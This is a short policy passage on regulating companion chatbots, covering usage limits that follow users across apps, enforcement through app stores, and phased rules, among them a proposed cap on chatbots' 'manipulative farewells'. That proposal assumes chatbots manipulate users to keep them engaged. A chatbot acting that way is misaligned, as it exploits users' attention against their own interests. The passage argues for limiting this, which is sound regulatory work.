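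Limits work better when they follow the user from one seller to another. Norway's loss limit covers every Multix terminal, while California's two-hour limit applies separately to each company's chatbots. A phone's operating system could add up the time spent in all companion apps, although it would miss conversations on a laptop. App stores can help enforce the law against foreign companies that ignore it. China enlisted app stores for its companion rules, but Belgium did not do so for its loot box ban.

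Tightening a rule in announced steps gives companies time to redesign their products and a reason to keep improving them. Some Chilean food makers met the final sodium limit months early. A chatbot law could cap the rate of manipulative farewells at 5% in its first year and 1% in its third, with an audit each time.
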